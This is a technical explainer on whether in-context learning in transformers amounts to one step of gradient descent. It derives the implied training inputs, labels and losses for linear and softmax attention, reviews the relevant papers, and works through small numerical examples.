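# The training data and loss implied by in-context learning in transformers

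## In-context learning, attention and one step of gradient descent

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed when people use the model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that presented GPT-3, studied the ability in what it called the few-shot setting: the model gets a few demonstrations of the task in its prompt, and nobody may update the weights. A shortened version of one GPT-3 prompt looks like this:

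```
Translate English to French:
sea otter => loutre de mer
peppermint => menthe poivrée
cheese =>
```

A capable model continues with "fromage". The prompt looks like a very small dataset, with two inputs that have answers and a third that has none. Normally, we would fit a model to the two pairs, adjusting its weights until its predictions came close to the answers, and then apply it to the third input. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out that in-context learning looks the same on the surface, since it takes in a training set and produces predictions on test examples. By that standard, even ordinary least squares, the textbook way to fit a line to points, is an in-context learner. But the language model's weights don't change as it reads the prompt, so it is unclear what, if anything, the model is fitting, and to what data.

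GPT-3 may learn nothing new from the demonstrations in a prompt. Its training data included plenty of French, and the demonstrations may only indicate which of its existing abilities the prompt calls for. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reproduces a note on the few-shot setting that deliberately leaves open whether the model learns a new task or recognises a pattern from training. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls these two possibilities skill learning and skill recognition. It classes explanations by gradient descent as skill learning, and Bayesian explanations, in which the model infers which familiar concept best accounts for the demonstrations, as skill recognition.

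A transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, contains attention layers, which carry information from one part of the prompt to another. According to the gradient-descent explanation of in-context learning, an attention layer's output is what a small second model would predict after one step of training on data made from the prompt. The small model is a mathematical description and isn't stored in the computer's memory. If this description is accurate, we should be able to write down the small model's training inputs, its labels, and the loss that the training step reduces.

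### Tokens and attention

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector x, a list of numbers. A demonstration is an input in the prompt paired with its answer, such as "sea otter => loutre de mer". It can span many tokens, so the number of tokens usually differs from the number of demonstrations. The query token is the token whose output is the prediction. In the prompt above, it is the last arrow, where the model predicts the next word.

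An attention layer has three matrices, W_K, W_V and W_Q, which are learned during training. The layer computes a key vector k_i = W_K x_i and a value vector v_i = W_V x_i for each token x_i, and multiplies the query token by W_Q to get a query vector q. It then compares q with each k_i, and the result determines how much of v_i goes into the output h.

The standard way to do this comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. The layer takes the dot product of q with each key and divides it by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors. It then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

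```
a_i = exp(k_i · q / √d) / Σ_j exp(k_j · q / √d)
h   = Σ_i a_i v_i
```

The weights a_i are positive and add up to one, so the output is a weighted average of the value vectors. Linear attention skips the exponential and the division, and uses the dot products as they are:

```
h = Σ_i v_i (k_i · q)
```

Suppose two tokens have keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values v_1 and v_2, and the query vector is (2, 1). The dot products are 2 and 1, so linear attention returns 2v_1 + v_2. Softmax attention, without the division by √d, returns about 0.73v_1 + 0.27v_2. Doubling the query vector doubles the linear output but shifts the softmax output towards the first token, to about 0.88v_1 + 0.12v_2.

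That difference explains why theorists so often start from linear attention. Each token's contribution is independent of the other tokens, and the output is proportional to the query vector. Under softmax, every weight depends on every token because the denominator sums over all of them. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) drop the softmax for this reason in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They also leave out the query token when they compute the keys and values, which they call a minor deviation from full self-attention. Full transformers also run several attention heads in parallel, each with its own three matrices, then pass each token through a small feed-forward network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). They stack many such layers.

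### One step of gradient descent

In the simplest case, the small second model is a linear model f(x) = Wx, which multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix W to give a prediction ŷ. A loss function scores the prediction against a label y, and lower scores are better. The standard loss for regression (predicting numbers rather than categories) is the squared error, ½‖ŷ − y‖², which is half the squared distance between prediction and label.

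The gradient of the loss with respect to W is a matrix of slopes. For each entry of W it gives the rate at which the loss rises as that entry grows. Gradient descent moves every entry a short way against its slope:

```
W_1 = W_0 − η ∇_W L
```

Here W_0 denotes the starting weights, ∇_W L is the gradient, and η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the length of the step.

In a linear model, the entry of W in row a and column b multiplies the input component x_b and affects only the prediction component ŷ_a. The derivative of the loss with respect to that entry is therefore its derivative with respect to ŷ_a, times x_b. The error signal e is minus the learning rate η times the gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction. For squared error, e equals η(y − ŷ), a fraction of the gap between label and prediction. The gradient step then changes the entry in row a and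 column b by e_a x_b.

A matrix that holds all the products of one vector's components with another's is an outer product, written e ⊗ x or e xᵀ. Suppose the starting weights are all zero, the learning rate is 0.1, the input is (1, 2) and the label is (3, −1). The first prediction is (0, 0), so the error signal is (0.3, −0.1), and the step adds this matrix to W:

```
e ⊗ x  =  |  0.3   0.6 |
          | −0.1  −0.2 |
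```

Multiplying an outer product by a new input z gives e (x · z), the error signal scaled by the dot product of the old and new inputs. In the example, feeding (1, 2) back in gives (1.5, −0.5), halfway to the label, while feeding in the perpendicular input (2, −1) gives zero. So one training example changes predictions only for inputs that have a nonzero dot product with its own. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) make the same point about a fully trained linear layer in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*. If a test input is perpendicular to every input the layer saw in training, the layer's output depends only on its initial weights.

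With several examples the total loss is a sum, the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and each example therefore adds one outer product:

```
W_1 = W_0 + Σ_i e_i ⊗ x_i
```

Some papers average the loss over the examples instead of summing it, which only rescales the learning rate. In a single step, all the error signals are computed from the same starting weights, so no example affects another's error signal and the order of the examples doesn't matter. Over many steps, the formula keeps the same form, as Irie and colleagues' version shows, but the later error signals depend on how the earlier steps changed W.

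The loss enters this formula only through the error signals, so two different losses that produce the same error signals at W_0 produce the same step. The updated weights therefore don't uniquely determine the loss.

### Three claims that people run together

"Transformers learn in context by gradient descent" can be a statement of algebra, of what transformers could do, or of what trained transformers actually do, and each requires quite different evidence.

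The algebraic claim is an identity that holds for any attention weights. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove such an identity for an attention layer followed by an MLP. Removing part of the prompt and making a particular change to the MLP's weights gives exactly the same output as keeping the whole prompt. They then rewrite these weight changes, token by token, as steps of gradient descent. The result holds for every prompt and all weights, including the random weights a network has before training. They call the weight change "implicit" because the hardware never computes it.

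Dherin and colleagues also acknowledge that the words "gradient descent" add little at this level of generality. If a weight matrix changes from W to W + G for any reason, we can define the loss L(W) = −trace(GᵀW)/h, where h is the learning rate and the trace multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. The gradient of this loss is −G/h, so a gradient step with learning rate h adds exactly G. Any weight change is therefore a gradient step on some loss. The form of G can still be informative, and so can whether the loss is related to the task in the prompt. The identity also holds for random weights, so it can't on its own explain why trained models translate "cheese" and untrained ones don't.

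Von Oswald and colleagues choose weight matrices with which a single linear attention layer performs one gradient step on a squared-error loss. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) built a more elaborate version from several transformer layers, including MLPs. It needs a constant number of layers, whose width grows in proportion to the dimension of the regression problem. Akyürek and colleagues say their proofs concern what it takes to "implement (though not necessarily learn)" the algorithm. Such constructions show that the architecture is expressive enough, but not that training arrives at those weights. Von Oswald and colleagues question whether training would find the weights in the construction by Akyürek and colleagues.

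Experiments on trained transformers are needed to show whether they mimic gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues use separate headings for the claims that linear attention "can" emulate gradient descent and that trained transformers "do" mimic it. A transformer that can emulate gradient descent may not learn to do so. Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer can take a gradient step, but when they trained transformers on noiseless regression problems, the predictions agreed much better with ordinary least squares than with one step of gradient descent.

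Most of these experiments train a small transformer only on regression problems, so even a clean result leaves open whether language models learn the same way. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, separate two hypotheses. The first is that, for a given task, some transformer weights, trained or built by hand, make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The second is that the equivalence holds for whatever weights emerge from pretraining on ordinary text, and for any well-defined task. Only the second is about language models as people use them, and Shen and colleagues argue that evidence for the first does little to support it. This seems right, because a network trained only on lists of inputs and labels can process every prompt as another such list, whereas a network trained on web text has to handle many other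 kinds of text.

Papers also differ on which model the gradient descent is supposed to train. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) starts from an identity for linear attention and concludes that in-context learning in GPT models is a kind of implicit finetuning, meaning further training of the language model itself. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) points out that the regression studies usually make a much more modest claim, about a gradient step on a small, shallow function. Dai and colleagues compared in-context learning with real finetuning on two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. The finetuning claim rests entirely on those comparisons, because the identity would hold whatever they had found, and later studies that tested language models dispute them.

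### The word "dual" and the origins of the idea

The literature calls the small second model the dual model. It is separate from the transformer, and its prediction after a gradient step equals the attention output. Ren and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, warn that "dual" is not used in the sense it has in optimisation theory, where the dual of a problem is a second optimisation problem whose solutions put bounds on the first. Here it means that running an attention layer forwards and training the dual model are two descriptions of the same result.

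The mathematics is much older than transformers. In 1964 Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer showed that the perceptron, an early learning machine, has two equivalent forms, one that keeps a set of weights and one that keeps the training examples and compares each new input with them. In 2022 Irie and colleagues restated this result for the weight matrices of modern networks, using the vocabulary of keys, values and queries, and stressed that none of the mathematics was new. Their training examples were ordinary training data, such as the images of handwritten digits that a small classifier had learned from. In one experiment they did give a language model a prompt, but only to find which passages of its training text got the highest attention weights. Work that treated the prompt's own contents as training data appeared at the end of that year. Akyürek and colleagues released their construction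 in November, and in December Dai and colleagues applied the 1964 equivalence in reverse, starting from an attention layer and treating the prompt's tokens as the training examples. Von Oswald and colleagues' paper also came out in December and appeared at a conference in 2023. In October 2023 Ren and Liu judged the comparison by Dai and colleagues to be more of a formal resemblance, because it specified neither the loss function nor the training data.

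## Finding the training pairs and the loss of a linear attention layer

Suppose we have a prompt and the weights of one linear attention layer. To write down the dual model, we need its training inputs, its test input, its starting weights, and a loss with labels. Comparing two formulas gives us everything except the loss and the labels, which are harder to find because several losses always share the same error signals.

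### Matching attention with a gradient step

After one gradient step, a linear model's prediction on a test input is its original prediction plus one correction for each training example. Since x_i already stands for a token, we write u_i for the training inputs and u_test for the test input:

```
f(u_test) = W_0 u_test + Σ_i e_i (u_i · u_test)
```

Linear attention has the same shape:

```
h = Σ_i v_i (k_i · q)
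```

The two agree term by term if W_0 is zero and we set

```
u_i    = k_i = W_K x_i         (training inputs)
u_test = q   = W_Q x_query     (test input)
e_i    = v_i = W_V x_i         (error signals)
```

Irie and colleagues proved this match in the opposite direction. They started from a linear layer trained by gradient descent and showed that its output is W_0 times the test input plus unnormalised attention over the whole training history, with the old inputs as keys and the old error signals as values.

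The value vectors match the error signals, which describe how the step changes the output. To turn these signals into labels, we first have to choose a loss.

The two-token example from the previous section shows how small the dual model is. The keys were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the values were v_1 and v_2, and the query was (2, 1). The gradient step builds a matrix with columns v_1 and v_2. Multiplying this matrix by (2, 1) gives 2v_1 + v_2, which is what linear attention returned. In GPT-2, each head's keys and values have 64 components, so with linear attention the dual model of one head would be a 64-by-64 matrix, or 4,096 weights.

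Zero isn't the only possible choice for W_0. A few-shot prompt contains the new question as well as the demonstrations, and the tokens of both contribute to the sum. Dai and colleagues separate them:

```
W_0 = Σ v_j ⊗ k_j    over the tokens of the new question
ΔW  = Σ v_i ⊗ k_i    over the tokens of the demonstrations
h   = (W_0 + ΔW) q
```

In the translation prompt, the starting weights come from the tokens of "cheese =>", and the update comes from the lines about the sea otter and peppermint. W_0 q is the head's output when the prompt has no demonstrations (the zero-shot setting). Dai and colleagues call the demonstrations' value vectors "meta-gradients".

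This split between starting weights and training data is a choice. Linear attention adds up the contributions of all tokens, so we could also count the instruction "Translate English to French:" as part of the starting weights, or count everything as training data. The advantage of Dai and colleagues' version is that W_0 represents the model before it gets any examples. But this is exactly true only in the first attention layer, and only if we ignore the change in the tokens' positions when we remove the demonstrations. In higher layers, the question's tokens already carry information from the demonstrations, which lower layers have mixed in. Their keys and values therefore differ from those in a prompt without demonstrations, so W_0 no longer matches the zero-shot model.

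### The training inputs and the test input come from different matrices

People prepare an ordinary model's training and test inputs in the same way, for example by rescaling all the photographs to the same size. In the dual model, the training inputs are tokens multiplied by W_K, but the test input is a token multiplied by W_Q, and the architecture doesn't require these matrices to be equal.

To see when the difference matters, write the dot product out in terms of the tokens:

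```
k_i · q = x_iᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q x_query = x_iᵀ B x_query,    where B = W_Kᵀ W_Q
```

The layer's output depends on W_K and W_Q only through their product B. Doubling W_K and halving W_Q would double every implied training input but leave every output unchanged. Von Oswald and colleagues note this freedom in their own construction, which requires only that the matrix products be correct. The individual numbers in an implied training input therefore mean little, but the layer does determine how strongly each training token affects each test token.

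The training and test tokens share a feature space if there's a single function F such that F(x_i) · F(x_query) equals x_iᵀ B x_query for all tokens. If F is a matrix, then B = FᵀF, which is symmetric. B is also positive semidefinite, meaning that xᵀBx is never negative, because xᵀBx is the squared length of Fx. Conversely, any symmetric positive semidefinite B has a square root that we can use as F. B must meet the same two conditions if F is nonlinear, because dot products don't depend on the order of the two vectors and the dot product of a vector with itself is never negative.

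Suppose B isn't symmetric. An extreme case is

```
B = | 0  1 |
    | 0  0 |
```

with two possible tokens, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). Then aᵀBb is 1, but bᵀBa and aᵀBa are both 0. A demonstration with token a changes the prediction for b, whereas a demonstration with b does nothing to the prediction for a. Even a demonstration with a does nothing to the prediction for a. In an ordinary linear model the influence of a on b always equals the influence of b on a, and training on any nonzero input with a nonzero error signal changes the prediction for that same input.

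A negative value of xᵀBx is worse. Suppose the prompt has one demonstration token and an identical query token. A small gradient step on a single example lowers its loss, so the prediction should move in the direction of the error signal v. Attention instead returns v times a negative number, which moves the prediction the opposite way. With W_Q = −W_K, this would happen for every token whose key isn't zero.

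We can avoid the problem of two feature spaces by using the raw tokens as inputs in both training and testing. The updated weights are then

```
W_1 = W_0 + (Σ_i v_i x_iᵀ) B
```

and B has become a preconditioner, a matrix that multiplies the gradient before the step. This description tolerates some asymmetry. To first order, the change in the loss depends only on the symmetric part of B, which is ½(B + Bᵀ), and the step can't increase the loss if the symmetric part has no negative eigenvalues. If it does have some, there are gradients for which the "descent" step goes uphill.

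Real language models fail even this weaker condition. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (O'Desky, 2026) computed the eigenvalues of the symmetric part for all 9,512 attention heads of fourteen pretrained models, including members of the GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM families and a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. In every head, exactly half of the nonzero eigenvalues were negative.

Training isn't responsible for this result. O'Desky proves that it follows from the dimensions of the matrices for almost any choice of weights, provided that the keys are at most half as long as the token vectors. In GPT-2 small, the keys have 64 components and the tokens 768. A short calculation shows why. For a single token x with key k and query vector q,

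```
xᵀBx = k · q = ¼ ‖k + q‖² − ¼ ‖k − q‖²
```

Because the token vectors have enough dimensions and W_K and W_Q are unrelated, every possible combination of k and q occurs for some token. The expression is negative when q = −k, so no head in these models gives its implied training and test inputs an exactly shared feature space. The same is true of an untrained model with random weights.

The negative eigenvalues might still be too small to matter, so O'Desky also compared their size with that of the positive ones. He classifies 57.4 percent of the heads as "positive-definite-like", meaning that the positive eigenvalues outweigh the negative ones by more than a small tolerance. Another 28.5 percent are close to balanced, and in 14.1 percent the negative eigenvalues dominate. The models differ a lot, with positive-definite-like heads making up 79.2 percent of the heads in the smallest OPT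 model but only 23.2 percent in the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM.

The label "positive-definite-like" is generous, however. O'Desky gives each head a pairing score, which equals one when the eigenvalues are perfectly symmetric around zero, and the median score of each model lies between 0.77 and 0.87. An inequality in the same paper implies that at a score of 0.77 the smaller half is at least about 70 percent as large as the bigger half, so neither half is negligible in a typical head. This near-symmetry also weakens a hypothesis by Migliarini that O'Desky takes as his starting point. Migliarini found that 33 of the 64 largest eigenvalues in one GPT-2 head were negative, and suggested that they caused the head's "self-suppressing" behaviour. If all heads have as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, the number of negative eigenvalues can't explain what is special about one head, though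 their sizes might.

How symmetric a query-key matrix is depends on what the model was trained to do. In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) compared encoder-only models such as BERT, which learn to fill in a missing token from the text on both sides, with decoder-only models such as GPT and LLaMA 3, which learn to predict the next token. The encoder-only models had clearly more symmetric query-key matrices across model families and across text, vision and audio. The paper's explanation is that each pair of tokens contributes an outer product to the training update of the query-key matrix. When a model predicts in both directions, each token of the pair is sometimes the context and sometimes the target, and the two contributions are roughly transposes of each other, whereas next-token prediction supplies only one of them.

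The models that people usually prompt with demonstrations are decoder-only, which is a problem for the dual-model account. But O'Desky found that, depending on the model, the matrices in 76 to 99 percent of heads were more symmetric than random weights would be, and some were almost entirely symmetric. The two studies are consistent if next-token training produces some symmetry, but less than fill-in-the-blank training.

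This affects how much the identity between attention and the dual model's prediction resembles learning from examples, but the identity itself is exact for any W_K and W_Q. Also, the eigenvalues cover every direction a token vector could take, and the tokens in real prompts may lie mostly in directions where the similarity is positive. Checking this would require looking at the key and query vectors of actual prompts.

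### Several losses give the same step

We now have the training inputs k_i and the error signals v_i, and we need a loss that produces them. Any loss will do if its gradient with respect to the prediction W k_i, taken at W_0, is −v_i/η for each token. The simplest candidate is the inner-product loss with the value vectors as labels:

```
L_inner(W) = −(1/η) Σ_i v_i · (W k_i)
```

The factor 1/η cancels the learning rate. The gradient with respect to the prediction is −v_i/η for every prediction, so this loss gives the right step from any starting point. Ren and Liu use the same form, with additional factors, for softmax attention.

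The squared-error loss also works if we choose its labels to suit:

```
L_square(W) = ½ Σ_i ‖W k_i − y_i‖²,    where y_i = v_i/η + W_0 k_i
```

At W_0 the gap between label and prediction is v_i/η, and multiplying it by the learning rate gives v_i again. To see what the two losses have in common, we can expand the square:

```
L_square(W) = L_inner(W) + ½ Σ_i ‖(W − W_0) k_i‖² + constant
```

The extra term is zero at W_0 and grows in every direction that changes a prediction on the training inputs. Its slope at W_0 is therefore zero, so a single gradient step from W_0 is the same with or without it. Away from W_0, the term matters a great deal because it gives the squared error a minimum, whereas the inner-product loss keeps falling as long as the weights keep growing in the same direction.

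Infinitely many other losses also work, since we can add any function that is flat at W_0. The learning rate isn't determined either. If we halve η and double v_i/η, the attention layer stays the same, but the squared-error labels move further from the starting predictions. So any claim that a layer trains on particular squared-error labels depends on an assumed learning rate.

The inner-product loss is somewhat suspect for a different reason. It is the same linear loss that Dherin and colleagues write down for any weight change G, with G set to the sum of v_i ⊗ k_i. We therefore learn nothing about the layer from the fact that the loss fits, only from what the labels v_i contain.

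Under Dai and colleagues' split, we still have a reason to prefer the inner-product loss. In a GPT model, each token receives information only from earlier tokens, so the demonstrations' keys and values don't depend on the question that follows them. W_0 does depend on the question, because it is made up of the question's tokens. The inner-product labels, v_i, therefore stay the same when the question changes, while the squared-error labels, v_i/η + W_0 k_i, change with it. A dataset whose labels depend on the test question would be very odd. If we set W_0 to zero, this argument no longer applies and the two losses fit equally well.

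Cross-entropy is the standard loss for classification and for training language models. A classifier computes one score, or logit, for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct class. In *Softmax ≥ Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) prove that linear attention can implement one gradient step on this loss if the starting weights are zero and the labels are one-hot, with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class.

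The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the label. With zero weights and C classes, every predicted probability is 1/C. The error signal for example i is therefore η(y_i − 1/C), where we subtract 1/C from every component of the label. This isn't what the inner-product loss gives, which (without the factor 1/η) is just ηy_i. But the logits for the test input differ only by

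```
(η/C) Σ_i (u_i · u_test)
```

and this number is the same for every class. Softmax ignores a number that we subtract from all the logits, so the class probabilities are identical.

In an example with three classes and a learning rate of 1, one demonstration belongs to class A and has a dot product of 2 with the test input, and another belongs to class B and has a dot product of 1. The inner-product loss gives logits of (2, 1, 0) and cross-entropy gives (1, 0, −1), but both lead to probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

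The agreement can fail if the starting weights aren't zero, because the initial probabilities then generally differ between examples and the extra term no longer shifts all the logits by the same amount. The outputs must also go straight into a softmax over classes, as they do in the one-layer model that Dragutinović and colleagues study. A softmax gives the same probabilities for (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1), but in the middle of a larger network, later layers receive the numbers themselves and can treat the two differently.

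### A layer that takes a squared-error step on the true labels

So far the weights were given, and the value matrix determined the labels. Von Oswald and colleagues instead start from an ordinary regression task and choose the weights so that the dual model trains on the task's own labels.

Their construction makes a strong assumption about the prompt. Each token holds a whole demonstration, with the input and the label stacked into one vector (x_i, y_i). From here on, x_i means only the input part. With N demonstrations, the matrices in block form are

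```
W_K = W_Q = | I  0 |      W_V = |  0    0 |      P = (η/N) I
            | 0  0 |            | W_0  −I |
```

where I is an identity matrix and P is a projection matrix that the layer applies to the result. W_0 holds the starting weights of the linear model that we want to train.

The layer then works as follows. The key matrix keeps the input and erases the label, so the key of a demonstration is (x_i, 0), and in the same way the query vector is (x_test, 0). The value matrix computes (0, W_0 x_i − y_i), which is the starting model's prediction minus the true label. Attention multiplies each of these differences by x_i · x_test and adds them up, and P multiplies the total by η/N. Finally, the layer adds the result to the token it started from, as transformer layers normally do. For a demonstration, the outcome is

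```
(x_j, y_j)  →  (x_j, y_j − ΔW x_j),    where ΔW = (η/N) Σ_i (y_i − W_0 x_i) x_iᵀ
```

ΔW is exactly one gradient step on the squared error averaged over the N demonstrations. The query token has no label, so von Oswald and colleagues set its label entry to −W_0 x_test. The layer changes this entry to −(W_0 + ΔW) x_test, and multiplying by −1 gives the updated model's prediction.

This layer has no mismatch between training and test inputs. Because W_K equals W_Q, the number xᵀBx is the squared length of the key and can't be negative. O'Desky's theorem doesn't apply, since it requires key and query matrices that vary independently.

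W_0 also has a different role here than in Dai and colleagues' account. It's part of the value matrix, so it's the same for every prompt and acts as a fixed first guess at the regression weights. If W_0 isn't zero, we have some reason to call the loss squared error, because the value matrix computes W_0 x_i − y_i, the starting prediction minus the label. A squared-error step needs this difference, while an inner-product step on the true labels doesn't. We could still describe the layer by an inner-product loss, but its labels would be the differences y_i − W_0 x_i instead of the labels in the prompt.

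A nonzero W_0 causes a practical difficulty too. In a standard attention layer, the query token also supplies a key and a value. With −W_0 x_test in its label place, its value would be (0, 2W_0 x_test), and the layer would treat the query as another training example. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore leave the query token out of the keys and values. If W_0 is zero, they can include it, because its value is then zero and adds nothing. In their experiments, W_0 was close enough to zero to do this when the attention weights started out small.

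With W_0 = 0, the prediction shrinks to

```
ŷ = (η/N) Σ_i y_i (x_i · x_test)
```

This formula alone doesn't determine whether the loss is squared error or the inner-product loss. It also isn't specific to transformers. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) reports that gated recurrent networks, an older type of model that reads its input one item at a time, learn to compute the formula when trained on the same regression task.

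The dual model's loss is distinct from the loss used to train the transformer. In these regression experiments, researchers train the transformer on the squared error between its prediction and the correct answer for the query. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single linear attention layer minimizes this training loss if and only if its effective linear predictor has the form of the sum above, with a suitable scale factor. This result strongly supports the formula, but it doesn't show that the dual model's loss is squared error, because a gradient step from zero on an inner-product loss gives the same predictor.

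The construction also depends on linear attention and on tokens that each hold a complete input and its label. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) restates the construction for starting weights of zero and warns that practical transformers violate its assumptions. The paper advises against using the construction to explain the in-context learning that people observe. That advice seems right for the construction taken on its own.

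### A worked example with two demonstrations

In a one-dimensional example, two demonstrations have inputs 1 and 2 and labels 2 and 4. Each label is double its input, so the true slope is 2 and the right answer for a query of 3 is 6. The dual model is f(x) = wx, and its single weight w starts at zero. We use a learning rate of 0.3 and average the gradient over the two pairs.

The tokens are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 0). In von Oswald and colleagues' layer, the keys are (1, 0) and (2, 0), the query vector is (3, 0), and the values are (0, −2) and (0, −4). The projection multiplies by 0.3/2 = 0.15. The label place of the query token therefore becomes

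```
0.15 × [ (−2)(1 × 3) + (−4)(2 × 3) ] = 0.15 × (−30) = −4.5
```

and changing the sign gives a prediction of 4.5.

Now we do the same thing by training the dual model. The average squared error and the average inner-product loss on the true labels are

```
L_square(w) = ¼ [ (w − 2)² + (2w − 4)² ] = 1.25w² − 5w + 5
L_inner(w)  = −½ [ 2w + 8w ]             = −5w
```

At w = 0, both losses have a slope of −5. A step with learning rate 0.3 takes w to 1.5 in both cases, and the prediction for the input 3 is 4.5, which is what the attention layer returned. We can't tell from this output alone which loss the dual model used.

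The two losses give different updates at the second step. At w = 1.5, the slope of the squared error has flattened to −1.25, so w increases by only 0.375. The slope of the inner-product loss is still −5, so w increases by another 1.5.

| Steps | w, squared error | Prediction for 3 | w, inner-product loss | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1.875 | 5.625 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
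| 3 | 1.969 | 5.906 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

Under squared error, each step moves the estimated slope three quarters of the remaining distance to the true slope. Under the inner-product loss, the estimate passes the true slope on the second step and keeps moving away from it, because the loss has no term that penalises a prediction for being too large.

Changing the starting point also makes the losses give different results. If w starts at 1, a squared-error step moves it to 1.75, while an inner-product step on the labels 2 and 4 moves it to 2.5. To get 1.75 from the inner-product loss, we would need to replace each label with the label minus the starting model's prediction, which gives 1 and 2.

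A single step on the inner-product loss can still predict well if the learning rate is right. With a learning rate of 0.4 instead of 0.3, the first step in this example would land exactly on the true slope of 2 under either loss. Von Oswald and colleagues find that training a transformer on many regression tasks sets this rate to the value that reduces the error most on average. With several input dimensions, one rate usually can't give an exact answer. The step from zero multiplies the true weights by η times the average of x_i x_iᵀ, and the result equals the true weights for every task only if that product is the identity matrix. This requires the input components to be uncorrelated and to have the same average square.

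The attention layer in the example also changes the demonstration tokens, from (1, 2) and (2, 4) to (1, 0.5) and (2, 1). The new label entries are the errors that remain after the first step, so a second layer with the same matrices would raise the prediction to 5.625, which matches two gradient steps on the squared error. If the first layer had updated only the query token, the second layer would use the original labels again and return 9.0, the inner-product result.

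## Softmax attention: the same pairs with a loss that depends on the query

Transformers in everyday use have softmax attention rather than linear attention. If we call the denominator of the softmax D, the output is

```
h = (1/D) Σ_i v_i exp(k_i · q),    where D = Σ_j exp(k_j · q)
```

We omit the factor √d because we can rescale the key and query vectors in advance. The exponential is fairly easy to include in a dual model. The division by D is harder, because D depends on the query and an ordinary training step finishes before anyone chooses a test input.

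### Turning the exponential into a dot product

The match between linear attention and a gradient step relied on the dot product k_i · q. To reuse it, we need a feature map φ, a function for which φ(k) · φ(q) equals exp(k · q). If keys and queries are single numbers, we can read φ off the power series:

```
exp(kq) = 1 + kq + (kq)²/2 + (kq)³/6 + ...
φ(k)    = (1, k, k²/√2, k³/√6, ...)
```

The dot product of φ(k) and φ(q) equals the series. For longer vectors, φ also contains products of their different components. A similarity function that can be written as a dot product of features is called a kernel.

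The dual model is now f(u) = Wφ(u), which is linear in its weights but not in its input u. The vector φ(u) has infinitely many entries. A finite list would be enough for the tokens in one prompt, but no finite list is exact for all possible vectors. To run the dual model on a computer, Ren and Liu use positive random features. They draw random vectors w from a normal distribution and compute exp(w · u − ½‖u‖²) for each one. For the same w, the product of this number for k and for q equals exp(k · q) on average, so averaging the products over many draws gives a good estimate.

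The exponential also stops a demonstration token from pushing the prediction for an identical query token away from the demonstration token's value vector, which can happen in linear attention. Since exp(k · q) is always positive, a softmax layer gives every token's value a positive weight. The influence between tokens is still asymmetric.

### The gradient step behind softmax attention

Ren and Liu prove that a softmax attention layer's output equals the dual model's prediction after one gradient step on the loss

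```
L(W) = −(1/(ηD)) Σ_i (W_V x_i) · Wφ(W_K x_i)
```

where the sum runs over the demonstration tokens. The training inputs are W_K x_i, the labels are W_V x_i and the test input is W_Q x_query, as for linear attention. The proof takes three lines. The gradient of the loss is −(1/(ηD)) Σ v_i ⊗ φ(k_i), so a step with learning rate η gives

```
W_1      = W_0 + (1/D) Σ_i v_i ⊗ φ(k_i)
W_1 φ(q) = W_0 φ(q) + (1/D) Σ_i v_i exp(k_i · q)
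```

The last sum is the demonstrations' share of the attention output. The remaining share comes from the tokens of the new question, and we get it by choosing

```
W_0 = (1/D) Σ_j v_j ⊗ φ(k_j)    over the tokens of the new question
```

The total D has to include both groups of tokens. With these choices W_1 φ(q) is exactly h, whatever the three weight matrices are.

The theorem covers the attention that language models use and does not require a regression task or tokens that hold a complete input and label, so it is much more general than the construction by von Oswald and colleagues. But the inner-product form of the loss is a choice here too, since other losses have the same gradient at W_0.

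### The "constant" D changes with every query

Ren and Liu call D a constant. It is constant while we differentiate with respect to W, but D, the loss and the updated weights all vary with the query vector.

We can see how much this matters in the one-dimensional example from the previous section, with keys 1 and 2 and values 2 and 4. Suppose attention covers only these two tokens, so that W_0 is zero. For a query of 3,

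```
D = e³ + e⁶ = 20.1 + 403.4 = 423.5
h = (2 × 20.1 + 4 × 403.4) / 423.5 = 3.91
```

For a query of 1, D is e + e² = 10.1 and the output is 3.46. If we trained the dual model with D = 423.5, it would predict 0.08 for the query 1. If we trained it with D = 10.1, it would predict about 164 for the query 3. So we can't train this dual model once and then use it on several test inputs, as we would with an ordinary model.

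If there are many keys, spread evenly over all directions, then D is nearly the same for all query vectors of equal length. The keys in a real prompt are not guaranteed to be spread this way.

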